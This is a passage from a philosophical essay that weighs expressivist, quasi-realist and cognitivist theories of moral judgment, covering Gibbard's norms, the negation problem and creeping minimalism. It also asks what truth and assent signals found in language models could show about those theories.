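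The same method gives the contents of more complex sentences. "Not" keeps the pairs that the original sentence rules out, "and" keeps the pairs in both sets, and "or" keeps the pairs in at least one. A conditional keeps the pairs where its first half fails or its second half holds. "If Ann lied, she did wrong" therefore keeps {(w1, n1), (w2, n1), (w2, n2)} and rules out only the case where Ann lied and lying is permitted. "Lying is wrong" contributes the same two pairs whether a speaker asserts it or puts it inside a conditional, as Geach required. Gibbard's norms can also accommodate Blackburn's point about approval, since a norm can forbid lying in every world, including worlds where everyone approves of it.

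These rules work the same way whether a judgment rules out a pair because of its world or because of its norm, so one logic covers both. The four pairs can form sixteen sets. Two are purely factual (Ann lied, or she did not), two are purely moral (lying is wrong, or it is not), and two are trivial because they keep every pair or none. The other ten mix facts and norms. A system with separate logics for facts and norms would need a third for these mixed claims. If we add the economy assumption, this is a formal reason to expect shared handling of negation, conditionals and assent.

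Such sharing doesn't seem to favour Gibbard over the realist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* points out that realists can use the same pairs. A realist who thinks that moral properties depend on natural ones can use the norms to represent different beliefs about *which* natural properties make an action wrong. Gibbard treats ruling out a norm as taking up a practical attitude, which he later described as a kind of planning, and the realist treats it as forming a belief, but the sets of pairs are the same. If the formal argument gives quasi-realists reason to expect a shared signal, it should give realists equal reason, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1.

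### Beliefs that do not describe

Quasi-realists can also say that people have moral beliefs. In a passage that Harold (2012) quotes, Blackburn writes that the state of mind behind an ethical commitment "is not located as a belief", but that "we may end up calling it a belief", though only after the explanatory work is done. He is allowing for *minimal belief*, the thin sense in which anyone who sincerely asserts a declarative sentence believes it. In this sense, a person who sincerely says that stealing is wrong believes it is, even if her state of mind is fundamentally one of disapproval.

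Anyone who argues against Blackburn from a shared signal to moral belief must therefore mean more than minimal belief, which he already grants.

Another position lies between Blackburn's and the cognitivist's. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Nondescriptivist Cognitivism*, argue that moral judgments are genuine beliefs that do not describe anything. They later called the view cognitivist expressivism, also the title of their 2006 chapter. They reject the assumption, which they find on both sides of the traditional debate, that every genuine belief represents the world as being a certain way. Cognitivism as this report defines it includes that assumption, so cognitivist expressivists are not cognitivists here, despite the name.

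Horgan and Timmons distinguish two basic kinds of belief. Someone who believes that Bertie will mail a certain parcel and someone who believes that he ought to are thinking about the same possible state of affairs, Bertie's mailing it. The first belief is an *is-commitment* to that state of affairs, a commitment about how the world is. The second is an *ought-commitment* to it, a commitment about how the world ought to be. Both count as beliefs because people express them in declarative sentences, use them in inferences and experience them as involuntary responses to reasons. For example, a person often can't help making a certain moral judgment given her evidence. Unlike ordinary factual beliefs, though, ought-commitments typically dispose people to act without the help of a prior desire.

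More complex beliefs are commitments of further kinds, which Horgan and Timmons define by their role in inference. For example, the belief that either Jeeves mailed the parcel or Bertie ought to mail it is neither a simple is-commitment nor a simple ought-commitment. On their account, it is the belief it is because a rational person who holds it and also believes that Jeeves did not mail the parcel will conclude that Bertie ought to mail it. They answer Geach in the same way, by saying that the meaning of "stealing is wrong" inside a conditional consists in what people may infer from the conditional together with other beliefs.

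This view comes close to predicting that a model will have a common component for assent and a difference in kind between moral and factual claims. In the toy example, where "Paris is in France" was near (2, 1) and "stealing is wrong" was at (1.5, −1), the first number would track commitment and the second would distinguish is-commitments from ought-commitments. The mixture of shared and specific signals that Ying and colleagues found roughly fits this pattern. But the second number might only track the topic, since a model presumably also distinguishes sentences about geography from sentences about chemistry. The difference would support Horgan and Timmons only if it were connected with guiding action.

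Even that would not distinguish Horgan and Timmons's view from every form of cognitivism. They say their framework is open to people who think moral beliefs describe the world. On such a view, the belief that Bertie ought to mail the parcel is both an ought-commitment to his mailing it and an is-commitment whose content is that it ought to be that he mails it. A cognitivist who holds this view would expect the same common component and the same link with action.

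Others doubt that there can be nondescriptive beliefs at all. Majors (2008), in *Cognitivist Expressivism and the Nature of Belief*, argues that belief is essentially descriptive, and *Troubles with Horgan and Timmons' nondescriptivist cognitivism* argues that Horgan and Timmons' notion of content is incoherent. Horgan and Timmons can reply to Majors that requiring beliefs to be descriptive assumes what they deny, but this reply is weaker if the account of belief behind the requirement is plausible on other grounds. If Majors is right, we should not call ought-commitments beliefs. They might still share a signal of assent with beliefs, because their role in assertion and inference would not change.

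### The negation problem

Nicholas Unwin noticed that expressivists have trouble with negation, a much simpler construction than the conditional. A "not" can go in three places in "Jones thinks that stealing is wrong", and each gives the sentence a different meaning. But if thinking that stealing is wrong is just disapproving of stealing, the sentence amounts to "Jones disapproves of stealing", which has only two places for a "not".

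| Jones's opinion | In terms of disapproval | In terms of "being for" |
|---|---|---|
| Jones does not think that stealing is wrong | Jones does not disapprove of stealing | Jones is not for blaming for stealing |
| Jones thinks that not stealing is wrong | Jones disapproves of not stealing | Jones is for blaming for not stealing |
| Jones thinks that stealing is not wrong | (nothing left) | Jones is for not blaming for stealing |

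The missing opinion is an ordinary one, such as Jones's conclusion, after thinking about stealing, that it is not wrong. This is different from having no view and from thinking that people ought to steal. Gibbard's pairs distinguish it from having no view, because a person who thinks that lying is not wrong has ruled out n1, while an undecided person has ruled out neither norm. But we can still ask what state of mind ruling out n1 is, and why it conflicts with disapproval of lying.

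Blackburn answers that Jones *tolerates* stealing, where tolerance is the weakest attitude that conflicts with disapproval. Schroeder objects that this takes the conflict for granted. Two beliefs, such as that it is snowing and that it is not, conflict because their contents contradict each other. Tolerance and disapproval are different attitudes towards the same thing, so their conflict needs another explanation.

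Schroeder's *Being For* (2008) supplies one by adding structure. Suppose that "stealing is wrong" expresses a single attitude, being for, directed at blaming people for stealing. This gives "not" a third place, shown in the right-hand column of the table. Being for blaming conflicts with being for not blaming because their contents contradict each other, just as the contents of conflicting beliefs do.

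Schroeder's method runs into difficulty with sentences that mix moral and factual claims, such as "Stealing is wrong or the shop is insured". The factual half must also express a state of mind, and the method allows only one basic attitude, so Schroeder treats factual beliefs as cases of "being for" as well. To believe that grass is green is to be for proceeding as if grass is green. The account needs further adjustments, and Schroeder doubts that it can be extended to tense, quantifiers such as "every", and words like "might" and "must". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the irony that noncognitivists began by separating moral from factual language, while this theory ends up explaining both with one attitude.

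Woods thinks expressivists can decline to give a deeper account of why approving and disapproving of the same thing conflict. The conflict is familiar, and perhaps no such account is needed. Horgan and Timmons, in their later work, likewise treat the conflict between a moral judgment and its negation as basic. Critics object that their view needs a very large number of basic conflicts and so explains little. But nobody has fully explained why contradictory beliefs conflict either, so it seems a bit harsh to hold expressivists to a higher standard.

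Which reply is right affects how we should interpret results from a model. If all judgments are cases of being for, as in Schroeder's theory, quasi-realists have as much reason as cognitivists to expect one signal for moral and factual claims and one way of negating them. If moral conflict is instead a clash between attitudes such as tolerance and disapproval, a separate signal for moral negation would not be very surprising. If neither reply works, that is a reason to doubt quasi-realism whatever we find in a model. We should include it in the odds we give quasi-realism before seeing the finding, and not count it again when we assess the finding.

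### Harcourt's dilemma

The other objection concerns the quasi-realist claim that moral talk can have all its familiar surface features, such as talk of truth and belief, even though it expresses practical states. Wright (1989), in *Misunderstandings Made Manifest*, asked whether this means treating moral assertions as only apparent assertions. Harcourt (2005), in *Quasi-Realism and Ethical Appearances*, turned the worry into a dilemma about whether moral talk *appears* to express states that represent the world.

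Suppose moral language does appear to express such states. Expressivists say it doesn't really express them, so the appearance is false. Quasi-realists promised to save the appearances, but they would have explained this one away. Blackburn sometimes seems to be in this position. Wright's *Comrades against Quietism* (1998) describes him as wanting room for the idea that the "propositional surface" of moral language may mask what is really going on.

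Now suppose that moral talk does not appear to express representational states. It has the same grammar and logic as factual talk, and we call claims of both kinds true or false. If these features do not make moral talk appear representational, it is hard to see how they could make factual talk appear representational. Harcourt argues that we would then no longer understand why ordinary descriptions should count as expressing representational states.

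A quasi-realist can reply that grammar isn't what makes factual judgments representational. My belief that the shop is shut represents the shop because, when things go well, the shop's being shut causes the belief and seeing the door open would end it. Ordinary speakers don't need a view about what makes judgments representational. They take some moral claims to be true, argue about them and change their minds, and quasi-realists can endorse all of that. The reply seems good to me, but it leaves quasi-realists with the substantial task of saying which relation to the world makes factual beliefs representational and showing that moral judgments lack it.

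Neither half of the dilemma makes a shared signal less likely if quasi-realism is true. If moral talk misleadingly appears to express representational states, a model that learns from it could pick up whatever creates that appearance. If the surface features of moral talk don't create that appearance, the model can still learn those features, which are the same for moral and factual claims.

### Which overlaps to expect

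These answers have different implications for different kinds of overlap. The implications below are reconstructed, since none of these philosophers was writing about language models. They assume that a model learns the patterns in people's moral talk and reuses its representations to some degree.

| Overlap between moral and factual claims | Quasi-realists | Early emotivists |
|---|---|---|
| One signal of assent when labelling claims true or false | Expect it | Do not expect it, unless they allow that "true" loosely expresses agreement |
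| The same inferences with "if", "not" and "or", including in mixed sentences | Expect it | Do not expect it |
| Treating claims as true whatever anyone thinks | Expect it | Do not expect it |
| A single mechanism for negation | Expect it on Gibbard's or Schroeder's account, tolerate it on Blackburn's | Do not expect it |
| The same route to a verdict and the same effects on action | Tolerate it in a model | Do not expect it |

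The last row needs some explanation. Quasi-realists think that people's moral judgments have a special connection with motivation. If those judgments arose exactly as factual beliefs do, and had no more influence on action, that would count heavily against quasi-realism. Quasi-realism is compatible with the same result in a language model, because a model might learn how people talk about right and wrong without acquiring any of the attitudes that the talk expresses.

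Early emotivists do worst on the second row. Treating "that's true" as a loose expression of agreement does not explain what "stealing is wrong" means in "if stealing is wrong", where the speaker is neither agreeing nor disapproving. If a model used the same signal for simple moral assertions and for those sentences inside conditionals, that would fit quasi-realism much better than Ayer's view, so probing embedded sentences looks more useful than collecting additional simple ones.

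But such a result would add little to what we already know. People reason with moral conditionals every day, as Geach observed long before there were language models. An emotivist who accepts that people talk this way but cannot explain why should still expect a model trained on their writing to learn the pattern. Most of the evidence against her comes from the human practice itself, and the model's imitation of that practice shouldn't count as independent evidence.

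## Find what still separates the theories

Early noncognitivists denied that moral claims are true, that people believe them and that they describe anything. Quasi-realists accept all three claims, but read "true", "believe" and "describe" in a minimal sense. In a 2004 paper, James Dreier called the resulting difficulty the problem of creeping minimalism. If quasi-realists can accept every sentence that realists accept, it is hard to say what the two sides still disagree about, and so what evidence could favour either of them.

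### How minimalism creeps

The problem builds up one word at a time. A quasi-realist who disapproves of stealing therefore judges, by her own theory, that stealing is wrong. Minimal principles then take her from that judgment to everything a realist would say about it.

| Word | Minimal principle | What she then accepts |
|---|---|---|
| True | It is true that *p* if and only if *p* | It is true that stealing is wrong |
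| Believe | Anyone who sincerely asserts that *p* believes that *p* | She believes that stealing is wrong |
| Property | A thing has the property of being F if and only if it is F | Stealing has the property of being wrong |
| Fact | It is a fact that *p* if and only if *p* | It is a fact that stealing is wrong |
| Represent | A sentence represents things as F if and only if it means that they are F | "Stealing is wrong" represents stealing as wrong |

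She can't easily use only some of these words minimally, because they depend on one another. Moretti argues in *On creeping minimalism and the nature of minimal entities* that nobody can use one of them minimally without using many of the others that way too. Moretti also quotes Dreier's diagnosis that minimalism "sucks the substance out of heavy-duty metaphysical concepts".

Blackburn accepts most of the claims in the table. Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, points out that Blackburn quoted the three claims by which Richard Boyd defines moral realism and wrote, "I agree to all these claims". The usual definition of cognitivism doesn't exclude Blackburn either, since a thorough minimalist can accept all of it.

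Distinguishing two kinds of truth could separate realists from quasi-realists, but most quasi-realists would reject the distinction. Realists would say that moral claims are TRUE, meaning that they correspond to a moral reality, and quasi-realists would say only that they are true. Most quasi-realists think that TRUE has no intelligible meaning, so they can't use it to describe their opponents. Akhlaghi (2023), in *The Problems of Creeping Minimalism*, argues that the two sides therefore can't agree on how to draw the line. Many realists regard being TRUE as part of what their realism claims for morality, so a line drawn without it seems to them to miss the point. If Akhlaghi is right, stating the dispute requires taking a side on what truth is.

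### What explains the judgment

Dreier's own solution was to ask which features of moral judgments explain their content, rather than which features the judgments have. In one example that Simpson quotes, Judith believes that knowledge is intrinsically good. Dreier invites each side to complete the sentence "Judith's believing this consists in nothing more than ...". A realist will mention goodness, perhaps by saying that Judith stands in a certain relation to knowledge and to the property of being good. An expressivist will mention a practical state, such as Judith's favouring knowledge for its own sake. The expressivist can agree that Judith has a belief and that it represents knowledge as good, but deny that this explains the content of her state of mind.

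Dreier means a *constitutive* explanation, an account of what having the belief consists in rather than how Judith came to have it. For example, being a widow consists in having had a spouse who died, while the spouse's heart attack explains how someone became a widow. Philosophers call proposals like Dreier's *explanationism*.

Matthew Chrisman objected that Dreier's test doesn't fit false beliefs. Suppose Suzy believes that a certain act of torture was permissible, and it was not. There is no fact of its being permissible, so her belief can't consist in a relation to that fact. Dreier can appeal to the *property* of permissibility instead, but Simpson pointed out that the test can still misclassify error theorists such as Mackie, who believe in neither moral facts nor moral properties. If they leave both out of their explanations, the test counts them as expressivists, although they think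 moral judgments are ordinary but false beliefs.

Simpson therefore moved the line. On one side are those who need representation to explain the content of moral judgments, whether or not they think there are moral facts. Simpson calls them representationalists, and they are what this dispute needs cognitivists to be. On the other side are expressivists, who explain the content without it. The two sides put the same claims in opposite orders:

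- On one cognitivist account, the word "good" tracks goodness, so it represents things as good, and so it means *good*.
- On an expressivist account, sentences with "good" in them express plans and attitudes, so the word means *good*, and so it represents things as good.

Simpson's dividing line is better for interpreting a shared signal because it puts error theory and realism on the same side. An inference from shared processing to moral belief would support both theories equally.

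The cognitivist account just given relies on tracking, a causal relation between a word and what it stands for. Simpson at first handled such cases by counting as representational anything to which representation might plausibly reduce. Simpson (2020), in *Creeping Minimalism and Subject Matter*, gave this up, partly because nobody had said which notions are representational. The new test is whether the explanation of a judgment's content mentions the judgment's *subject matter*, meaning what it is about. Take Ella, who believes that stealing is wrong. If her belief has that content because it involves a concept whose function is to track wrongness, the explanation mentions wrongness and is cognitivist. If it has that content because it is a plan not to steal, the explanation does not mention wrongness and is expressivist. Mentioning wrongness does not commit anyone to its existence, so error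 theorists still count as cognitivists.

The test also gives sensible results outside ethics. Someone might explain thinking that rain is probable as being ready to bet on rain at certain odds, without mentioning probability. A rival might explain it as having a belief about how often it rains in similar conditions, and hold that probability is just this kind of frequency. The rival does mention probability, under another name, in the same way that a realist mentions goodness when saying that "good" tracks the maximising of pleasure because that is what goodness is.

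### Cases that fall on the wrong side

Ralph Wedgwood, a realist, explains moral and other normative concepts partly by their role in practical reasoning. Roughly, someone who thinks that one option is better than another is committed to preferring the first. This explanation does not seem to mention betterness, so the subject matter test might count Wedgwood as an expressivist. Simpson replies that Wedgwood also relies on the idea of a *correct* preference, which is part of the subject matter. But Simpson concedes that the view might well count as non-representational if Wedgwood could do without that idea. Simpson thinks this would not be a serious problem, since the view is unusual for a realist anyway.

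The test might also count some expressivists as cognitivists. An expressivist may think that nobody can describe the attitude behind a moral judgment without using moral words. She might say that to judge stealing wrong is to feel a particular kind of anger towards it, and that we can identify this kind only as the anger that wrongdoing calls for. Her explanation mentions wrongness, yet she still takes the judgment to be an attitude. One could revise the test again, but philosophers have already tried to draw the line between the theories using facts, properties, representation and subject matter, and each revision has met a new exception. It is reasonable to wonder whether there is a line to find, or whether we should even want one. Someone who explained *all* language in terms of use might be happy to call her own view a form of realism about ethics.

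Explanationists could also ask what the content of a moral judgment is, as opposed to why it has that content. An expressivist may claim that we could fully describe what Ella is thinking without mentioning wrongness, by saying that she is thinking about stealing with disapproval. A cognitivist will say that this description leaves something out. Wedgwood can agree, because describing the preferences that a belief about what is better commits one to need not fully describe the belief. This question handles Wedgwood and error theory, but the dispute then depends on whether a description is complete, and it is not obvious how any observation could settle that.

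### Whether minimalists can use these explanations

A different kind of objection is that minimalists aren't entitled to the explanations that explanationism needs. Minimalists say both when words like "true" and "represents" apply and why they do. On their view, the claim that grass is green is true because grass is green, and the sentence "grass is green" represents grass as green because it means that grass is green. If so, representation can't explain what a sentence means, whatever the sentence is about.

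Taylor (2020), in *Deflationism, Creeping Minimalism, and Explanations of Content*, argues that several proposed solutions to Dreier's problem fail for this reason. Their defenders accept deflationism and then rely on explanations of content that are incompatible with it. The trouble is easiest to see with Simpson's original line:

1. According to minimalists, representation never explains the content of a judgment.
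2. To be an expressivist about a topic is to hold that representation does not explain the content of judgments about it.
3. So minimalists are expressivists about every topic.

On this reasoning, a minimalist must be an expressivist about both "Paris is in France" and "stealing is wrong". Huw Price welcomes that conclusion, though Simpson has since argued that Price's arguments do not show that expressivism limited to ethics is unstable. Most quasi-realists want a contrast between the two claims, and without one, the question of whether a signal shared by both is surprising would not arise.

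Simpson answers that minimalism does not extend to causal tracking. A word that means *red* trivially represents things as red, but it is a substantive further claim that the word tracks redness, since a word can have a meaning without tracking anything. A minimalist can therefore explain the meaning of "table" or "red" by tracking, and deny that anything similar explains the meaning of "wrong".

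In *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism*, Golub makes this answer one half of a dilemma. If realism about a topic requires explaining meaning by representation in general, minimalists cannot be realists even about tables and chairs, because they reject such explanations everywhere. If realism instead requires explaining meaning by causal tracking, minimalists can be realists about tables, but many moral realists no longer count as realists. Non-naturalists such as David Enoch think that moral facts have no effects, so nothing could causally track them.

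The test might be that a realist must use either causal tracking or an alternative that suits non-naturalists. Golub considers two such alternatives. One is that moral properties are "reference magnets", which attract our words because they are metaphysically special. The other, from Enoch, is that evolution pushed us towards ways of thinking that happen to match the moral facts. Both rely on a robust relation of reference, which minimalists reject. Golub concludes that a minimalist expressivist can be a realist in the full sense, and welcomes this because it lets us keep what is attractive in both expressivism and realism.

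The argument depends on what counts as a solution. Golub wants a single distinction, stated in terms a minimalist can accept, that separates expressivism from every standard form of realism. Simpson asks for less and does not think every cognitivist theory has to be compatible with minimalism. Someone weighing evidence can ask only for a difference between the two theories she is comparing. Golub leaves one such difference in place. Expressivists who call themselves realists still deny that tracking explains what "wrong" means, while naturalist realists such as Boyd say that it does.

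In *The Failures of Mainstream Solutions to the Problem of Creeping Minimalism*, Lu sorts the possible responses into rejecting minimalism, accepting part of it, and reinterpreting expressivism within a minimalist account of all meaning. Most proposals are of the last kind, and Lu argues that they all fail because minimalism can extend to the notion of explanation too. Suppose, for example, that a realist says Ella believes stealing is wrong because she is sensitive to its wrongness. A quasi-realist could say the same thing as a moral compliment to Ella, meaning roughly that she disapproves of the right things and would not have disapproved of stealing if it had been harmless.

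But this may not give the quasi-realist everything the realist meant. Golub once suggested that expressivists could accept realist explanations of content as claims made within ethics, but has since withdrawn the suggestion and now agrees with Dreier that such claims have no explanatory value in a theory of meaning. If they are right, "because" is harder to deflate than "true". A thorough minimalist can still deflate "because" too, but then she can no longer say why her own account of moral judgment explains anything.

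Dreier has become more relaxed about the problem of distinguishing quasi-realism from non-naturalist realism. *The real and the quasi-real* (2018) surveys several ways to draw the distinction and suggests that different ones suit different purposes.

### Two communities nobody could tell apart

Even if a difference remains, it may not matter much. *Quasi-Realism for Realists* (Streumer 2025) compares quasi-realism with a reductive form of realism, on which "wrong" ascribes an ordinary descriptive property. In the version relevant here, that property is being disapproved of by whoever is assessing the judgment. This theory is cognitivist and closely related to subjectivism. It treats Ella's judgment as a belief about disapproval, whereas quasi-realism treats the judgment as disapproval itself.

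An obvious objection to reducing wrongness to our disapproval is that stealing would stop being wrong if we stopped disapproving of it. Streumer's reductive realist replies by adapting Blackburn's reading of "stealing would be wrong even if we approved of it". Blackburn takes the sentence to express disapproval, while the reductive realist takes it to ascribe to stealing the property of being something the speaker disapproves of even in a world where people approve of it. Both can therefore accept the sentence.

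Streumer then imagines two communities. Quasi-realism is true of one and this reductive realism is true of the other, but they are otherwise exactly alike. Their members approve and disapprove of the same things, accept the same moral sentences, call the same ones true and draw the same inferences. If you knew that you lived in one of these communities, how could you find out which?

Asking people whether lying is wrong *because* they disapprove of it would not help, since members of both communities will say no and mention something like the damage lying does to trust. People in one community disapprove of lying and people in the other believe that they disapprove of it, which could affect their motivation. Streumer thinks that this difference would probably be too small to detect, because quasi-realists already allow that people sometimes fail to act on their moral judgments. If you asked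 people how their moral words are connected to their attitudes, most would not understand the question, and the philosophers among them would disagree about the answer. Streumer suggests that the remaining difference may be unimportant, and that linguists may find both theories equally good interpretations of the same facts.

This seems right about conversation and behaviour, but a little hasty about mechanisms. Disapproving of gossip is different from believing that one disapproves of it. For example, someone can sincerely condemn gossip and then notice how much she enjoys it. Someone who could look inside a member of each community might ask whether that person's moral judgments depend on a representation of their own attitudes. Streumer could reply that both descriptions fit a single mechanism, so there is no further difference to find. Whether they do is partly an empirical question,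 and the story of the two communities does not answer it.

Streumer also thinks that robust realists, who believe in moral properties that no descriptive term picks out, would find the same thing missing from both communities. Suppose Fred thinks lying is wrong and Susan thinks it is not. Robust realists hold that Fred and Susan cannot both be right, each as judged from their own standpoint. The other two theories seem to allow this, although neither Fred nor Susan could say so, because each calls the other mistaken. Streumer thinks the important question is whether moral truth depends on a perspective in this way, and that it matters much less whether moral judgments are beliefs or attitudes.

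### Wright's marks of realism

Crispin Wright had already proposed tests for a similar purpose in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). He granted that claims about morals, and even about comedy, can be true in a minimal sense. He then looked for further features that would make realism about a subject more appropriate.

He called one of them *cognitive command*. A subject has it if we can know in advance that any disagreement about it not due to vagueness must involve a cognitive failing, such as missing information, faulty reasoning, inattention or prejudice. If two people count the chairs in a room and get different numbers, at least one of them has made a mistake, but two people can perhaps disagree about whether a joke is funny without either making one.

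The test is useful only if it can identify the failing independently of the moral claim in dispute. Anyone who thinks stealing is wrong, whether quasi-realist or realist, will say that a person who denies it has made a mistake, which sounds like a cognitive failing. The revealing case is someone who knows all the ordinary facts about an act of cruelty, reasons flawlessly, and does not mind it. A quasi-realist can condemn her as callous, but a realist who accepts cognitive command for ethics has to say that she has failed to detect or work out something.

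Wright's other main test, which he called *width of cosmological role*, concerns what the facts explain. The wetness of some rocks explains why people believe that they are wet, but also why someone slipped on them and why lichen grows there, neither of which depends on what anybody believes about the rocks. Does the wrongness of an act explain anything in this way, or does it have effects only through people's moral opinions? Naturalist realists may say that an unjust regime is unstable because it is unjust, even if nobody there has thought of it as unjust. Their opponents will say that hunger and humiliation fully explain the instability.

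Minimalism weakens these tests less than it weakens truth as a test, because the minimal principle for facts does not establish that a fact has any physical effects. But they test for realism about a subject, not for what state of mind a judgment is. If moral disagreement can be faultless and moral facts explain nothing beyond our opinions, subjectivists can still hold that moral judgments are beliefs. Finding that moral facts explain nothing would not trouble error theorists either, since they think there are no such facts. Moretti similarly argues that the dispute between realists and antirealists survives creeping minimalism, while a dispute framed as one between realists and noncognitivists becomes unfruitful. Settling the surviving dispute would not show whether moral judgments are beliefs.

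### What evidence would have to be about

Whether any finding can favour one theory over another therefore depends on an unsettled philosophical argument. If explanationists are right, cognitivists and expressivists disagree about what makes a state of mind the judgment that stealing is wrong, and evidence can favour one side only if it bears on that question. A signal that accompanies assent to both moral and factual claims does not bear on it, because both sides already agree that people accept moral claims and call them true. Evidence about what moral judgments depend on and what they lead to is more relevant.

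If explanationists are wrong and minimalism is right, the theories make all the same claims and so give every finding the same probability. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for any measurement of any system, human or artificial, however good the instruments are. Someone who takes this possibility seriously should state the ratio for a particular finding on the assumption that the theories differ, and separately state how likely she thinks it is that they do, rather than shrink the ratio to reflect her doubt.

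Someone who rejects minimalism can still ask whether moral judgments represent the world in a robust sense. Answering that question would require evidence of how those judgments are connected to what they are supposed to represent, which a shared signal of assent does not provide.

| Author | Conclusion | Can evidence separate the theories? |
|---|---|---|
| Dreier | They differ in what explains a moral judgment, though other lines may suit other purposes | Yes, if it bears on the explanation |
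| Simpson | They differ in whether the explanation mentions the subject matter | Yes, on the same condition |
| Taylor | Deflationists are not entitled to the explanations they use to draw the line | Not on those terms, which is a reason to doubt deflationism |
| Golub | Minimalist expressivism is compatible with realism | Not from realism as such, but possibly from realism based on tracking |
| Lu | Solutions within a global minimalist account of meaning fail | No, for anyone who stays within such an account |
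| Akhlaghi | No way of drawing the line is acceptable to both sides | Only relative to one side's view of the dispute |
| Streumer | What separates quasi-realism from reductive realism is unimportant | Probably not those two, though robust realism differs from both |
| Wright | Subjects differ in how far they support realism | Yes, about realism, but not about whether moral judgments are beliefs |

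Explanationism seems more defensible than the number of objections suggests, because most of them are to drawing a single line that would suit every theory, and a comparison between two well-specified theories does not need one. The harder problem is that the explanation at issue is constitutive, while experiments reveal causes. Suppose Ella's moral judgments reliably respond to acts that cause suffering and reliably lead her to avoid and condemn those acts. A tracking theorist will say that the first connection gives her judgments their content, and an expressivist will say that the second does, but they can agree on every causal fact about Ella. Christine Tiefensee, whose argument Simpson discusses, adds that an expressivist who thinks wrongness just is causing suffering can agree that wrongness causes Ella's judgments. The expressivist only has to deny that this is why they are judgments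 about wrongness.

To make progress, we need cases where one of the two connections varies while the other stays the same. Streumer describes two communities whose use of the word "wrong" tracks different properties: in Susan's, failing to maximise happiness, and in Fred's, breaking Kant's categorical imperative. Suppose that both communities use the word to condemn. If we think that Susan and Fred disagree when one calls a lie wrong and the other denies it, we are treating condemnation as fixing the word's meaning, whereas if we think that they are talking past each other, we are treating the tracked property as fixing it. An experiment on a person or a model might show which connection is present, or which survives when the other is removed, but we would need a theory of meaning to determine which one makes the judgment a moral one.

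## Decide whose moral judgments the finding is about

Cognitivists and noncognitivists disagree about what people are doing when they judge that stealing is wrong, but a probe measures a language model. Anyone who wants to use the measurement in the dispute has to say how the model is connected to people. The result could be evidence about any of three things:

- the patterns of moral talk in the text the model learned from
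- the psychology of the people who wrote that text
- the model's own states, if any of them count as moral judgments

A result can be evidence about the text but not about the other two. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotional cues to descriptions of conduct and asked seven models how acceptable the conduct was. Positive cues raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them, enough to reverse up to 20% of the models' yes-or-no verdicts. In *Empirical resolutions to metaethical debates* (2015), the philosopher Jesse Prinz describes a similar effect in people, whose moral judgments became more severe after he and two colleagues gave them a bitter drink.

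In people, this is some evidence that emotion helps to produce moral judgments. The models drank nothing, and their ratings can be explained by their training text, in which condemnation tends to appear near words for anger and disgust. If copywriters had written all of this text while feeling nothing about the conduct they described, and had only followed the convention that angry narrators condemn, a model trained on it would shift its ratings in the same way. So we can't tell from the shift whether emotion moved the writers or whether the model feels anything.

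The point generalises. What goes on in people's minds can affect a model only through what they write, including the ratings they give to a model's answers in later training. Let S be the shared signal and T everything people wrote that went into training. Then, for theories about human moral judgment,

P(S given T and cognitivism) = P(S given T and noncognitivism) = P(S given T)

This equation is a reconstruction, but it is hard to see how it could fail. Even if it holds, models can still help us learn about people. Nobody has read all of T, and a model might reveal patterns in it that no linguist has noticed and that are more probable on one theory than the other. The evidence would then be the text itself, which the model helped us analyze.

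### What a model gains by treating moral and factual claims alike

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), explain that in the first phase of training, developers give a model the start of a text and adjust the model to assign a higher probability to the word that comes next in the text. This directly trains the model to find plausible continuations, not to represent truth.

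Suppose a character in a novel says that stealing is wrong and another replies "I agree". The next words are more likely to be "it hurts people" than "it's harmless". If the first character had said that the shop was shut, "the lights are off" would be more likely than "I can see customers inside". In both cases the model predicts better if it tracks which claim the second character has accepted. The same applies to replies like "that's true" and "no, it isn't", and to arguments like the one about getting your brother to steal, since a writer who has accepted the premises will probably accept the conclusion.

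Given the economy assumption, we should expect a model to use some of the same processing for moral and factual claims, whatever moral judgments turn out to be.

The text also contains differences between moral and factual claims for a model to learn. *Expression and Meaning* compares "Hunting for sport is wrong" with "Hunting for sport is expensive", which have the same grammar. Motivational internalists think that nobody can competently make the first claim while being completely indifferent to hunting, though anyone can make the second while indifferent. If people who call hunting wrong buy fewer rifles, and writers describe them that way, learning this pattern will help a model predict text. We therefore have reason to expect that a model trained on text prediction will have some signals specific to moral claims as well as some shared with factual claims.

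### How a truth signal can grow out of frequency

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a more specific explanation of truth signals. They start from the hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

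They tested the idea on artificial data. Each training example consists of a subject and an attribute, followed by another subject and another attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". In a proportion ρ of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are 100 possible attributes. If a model has learned all the correct attributes but doesn't use whether the first pair was correct, the best probability it can give the second correct attribute is 0.8 + 0.2/100 = 0.802. If it does use the first pair, it can raise this to almost 1 after a correct pair and lower it to 0.01 after an incorrect one. With a very large number of attributes, the reduction in average log loss approaches −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ), which is about 0.72 bits per example when ρ is 0.8.

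A very small model, with a single layer, exploits this in four steps:

1. It memorises the usual attribute of each subject, so that "capital of France" calls up "Paris".
2. When it reads a subject and an attribute, it adds the attribute it expected and subtracts the one it found. If the two match, they largely cancel out. If the text has "Rome" instead, both remain.
3. The resulting activation vector is therefore shorter after a correct pair than after an incorrect one.
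4. A normalisation step then rescales every vector to the same length. This magnifies whatever is left after a correct pair, which makes the model more confident about the next attribute.

The last step, normalisation, also lets a simple probe read truth. For example, a vector might have one number for Paris, one for Rome and a third that always starts at 1. After "Paris" the vector is (0, 0, 1), which already has length 1 and so stays the same. After "Rome" it is (1, −1, 1), which normalisation shrinks to about (0.58, −0.58, 0.58). The third number was 1 in both cases before normalisation but now differs, so a probe can use it to tell them apart. In the experiments, too, probes could separate true from false only after normalisation.

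Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on data in which 99% of the examples were correct. It memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches, but the truth signal emerged only after about 7,500. Small models trained on simple English sentences developed in the same order. The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. The probability it assigned to the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones, and adding the truth direction to its activations tended to raise that probability again.

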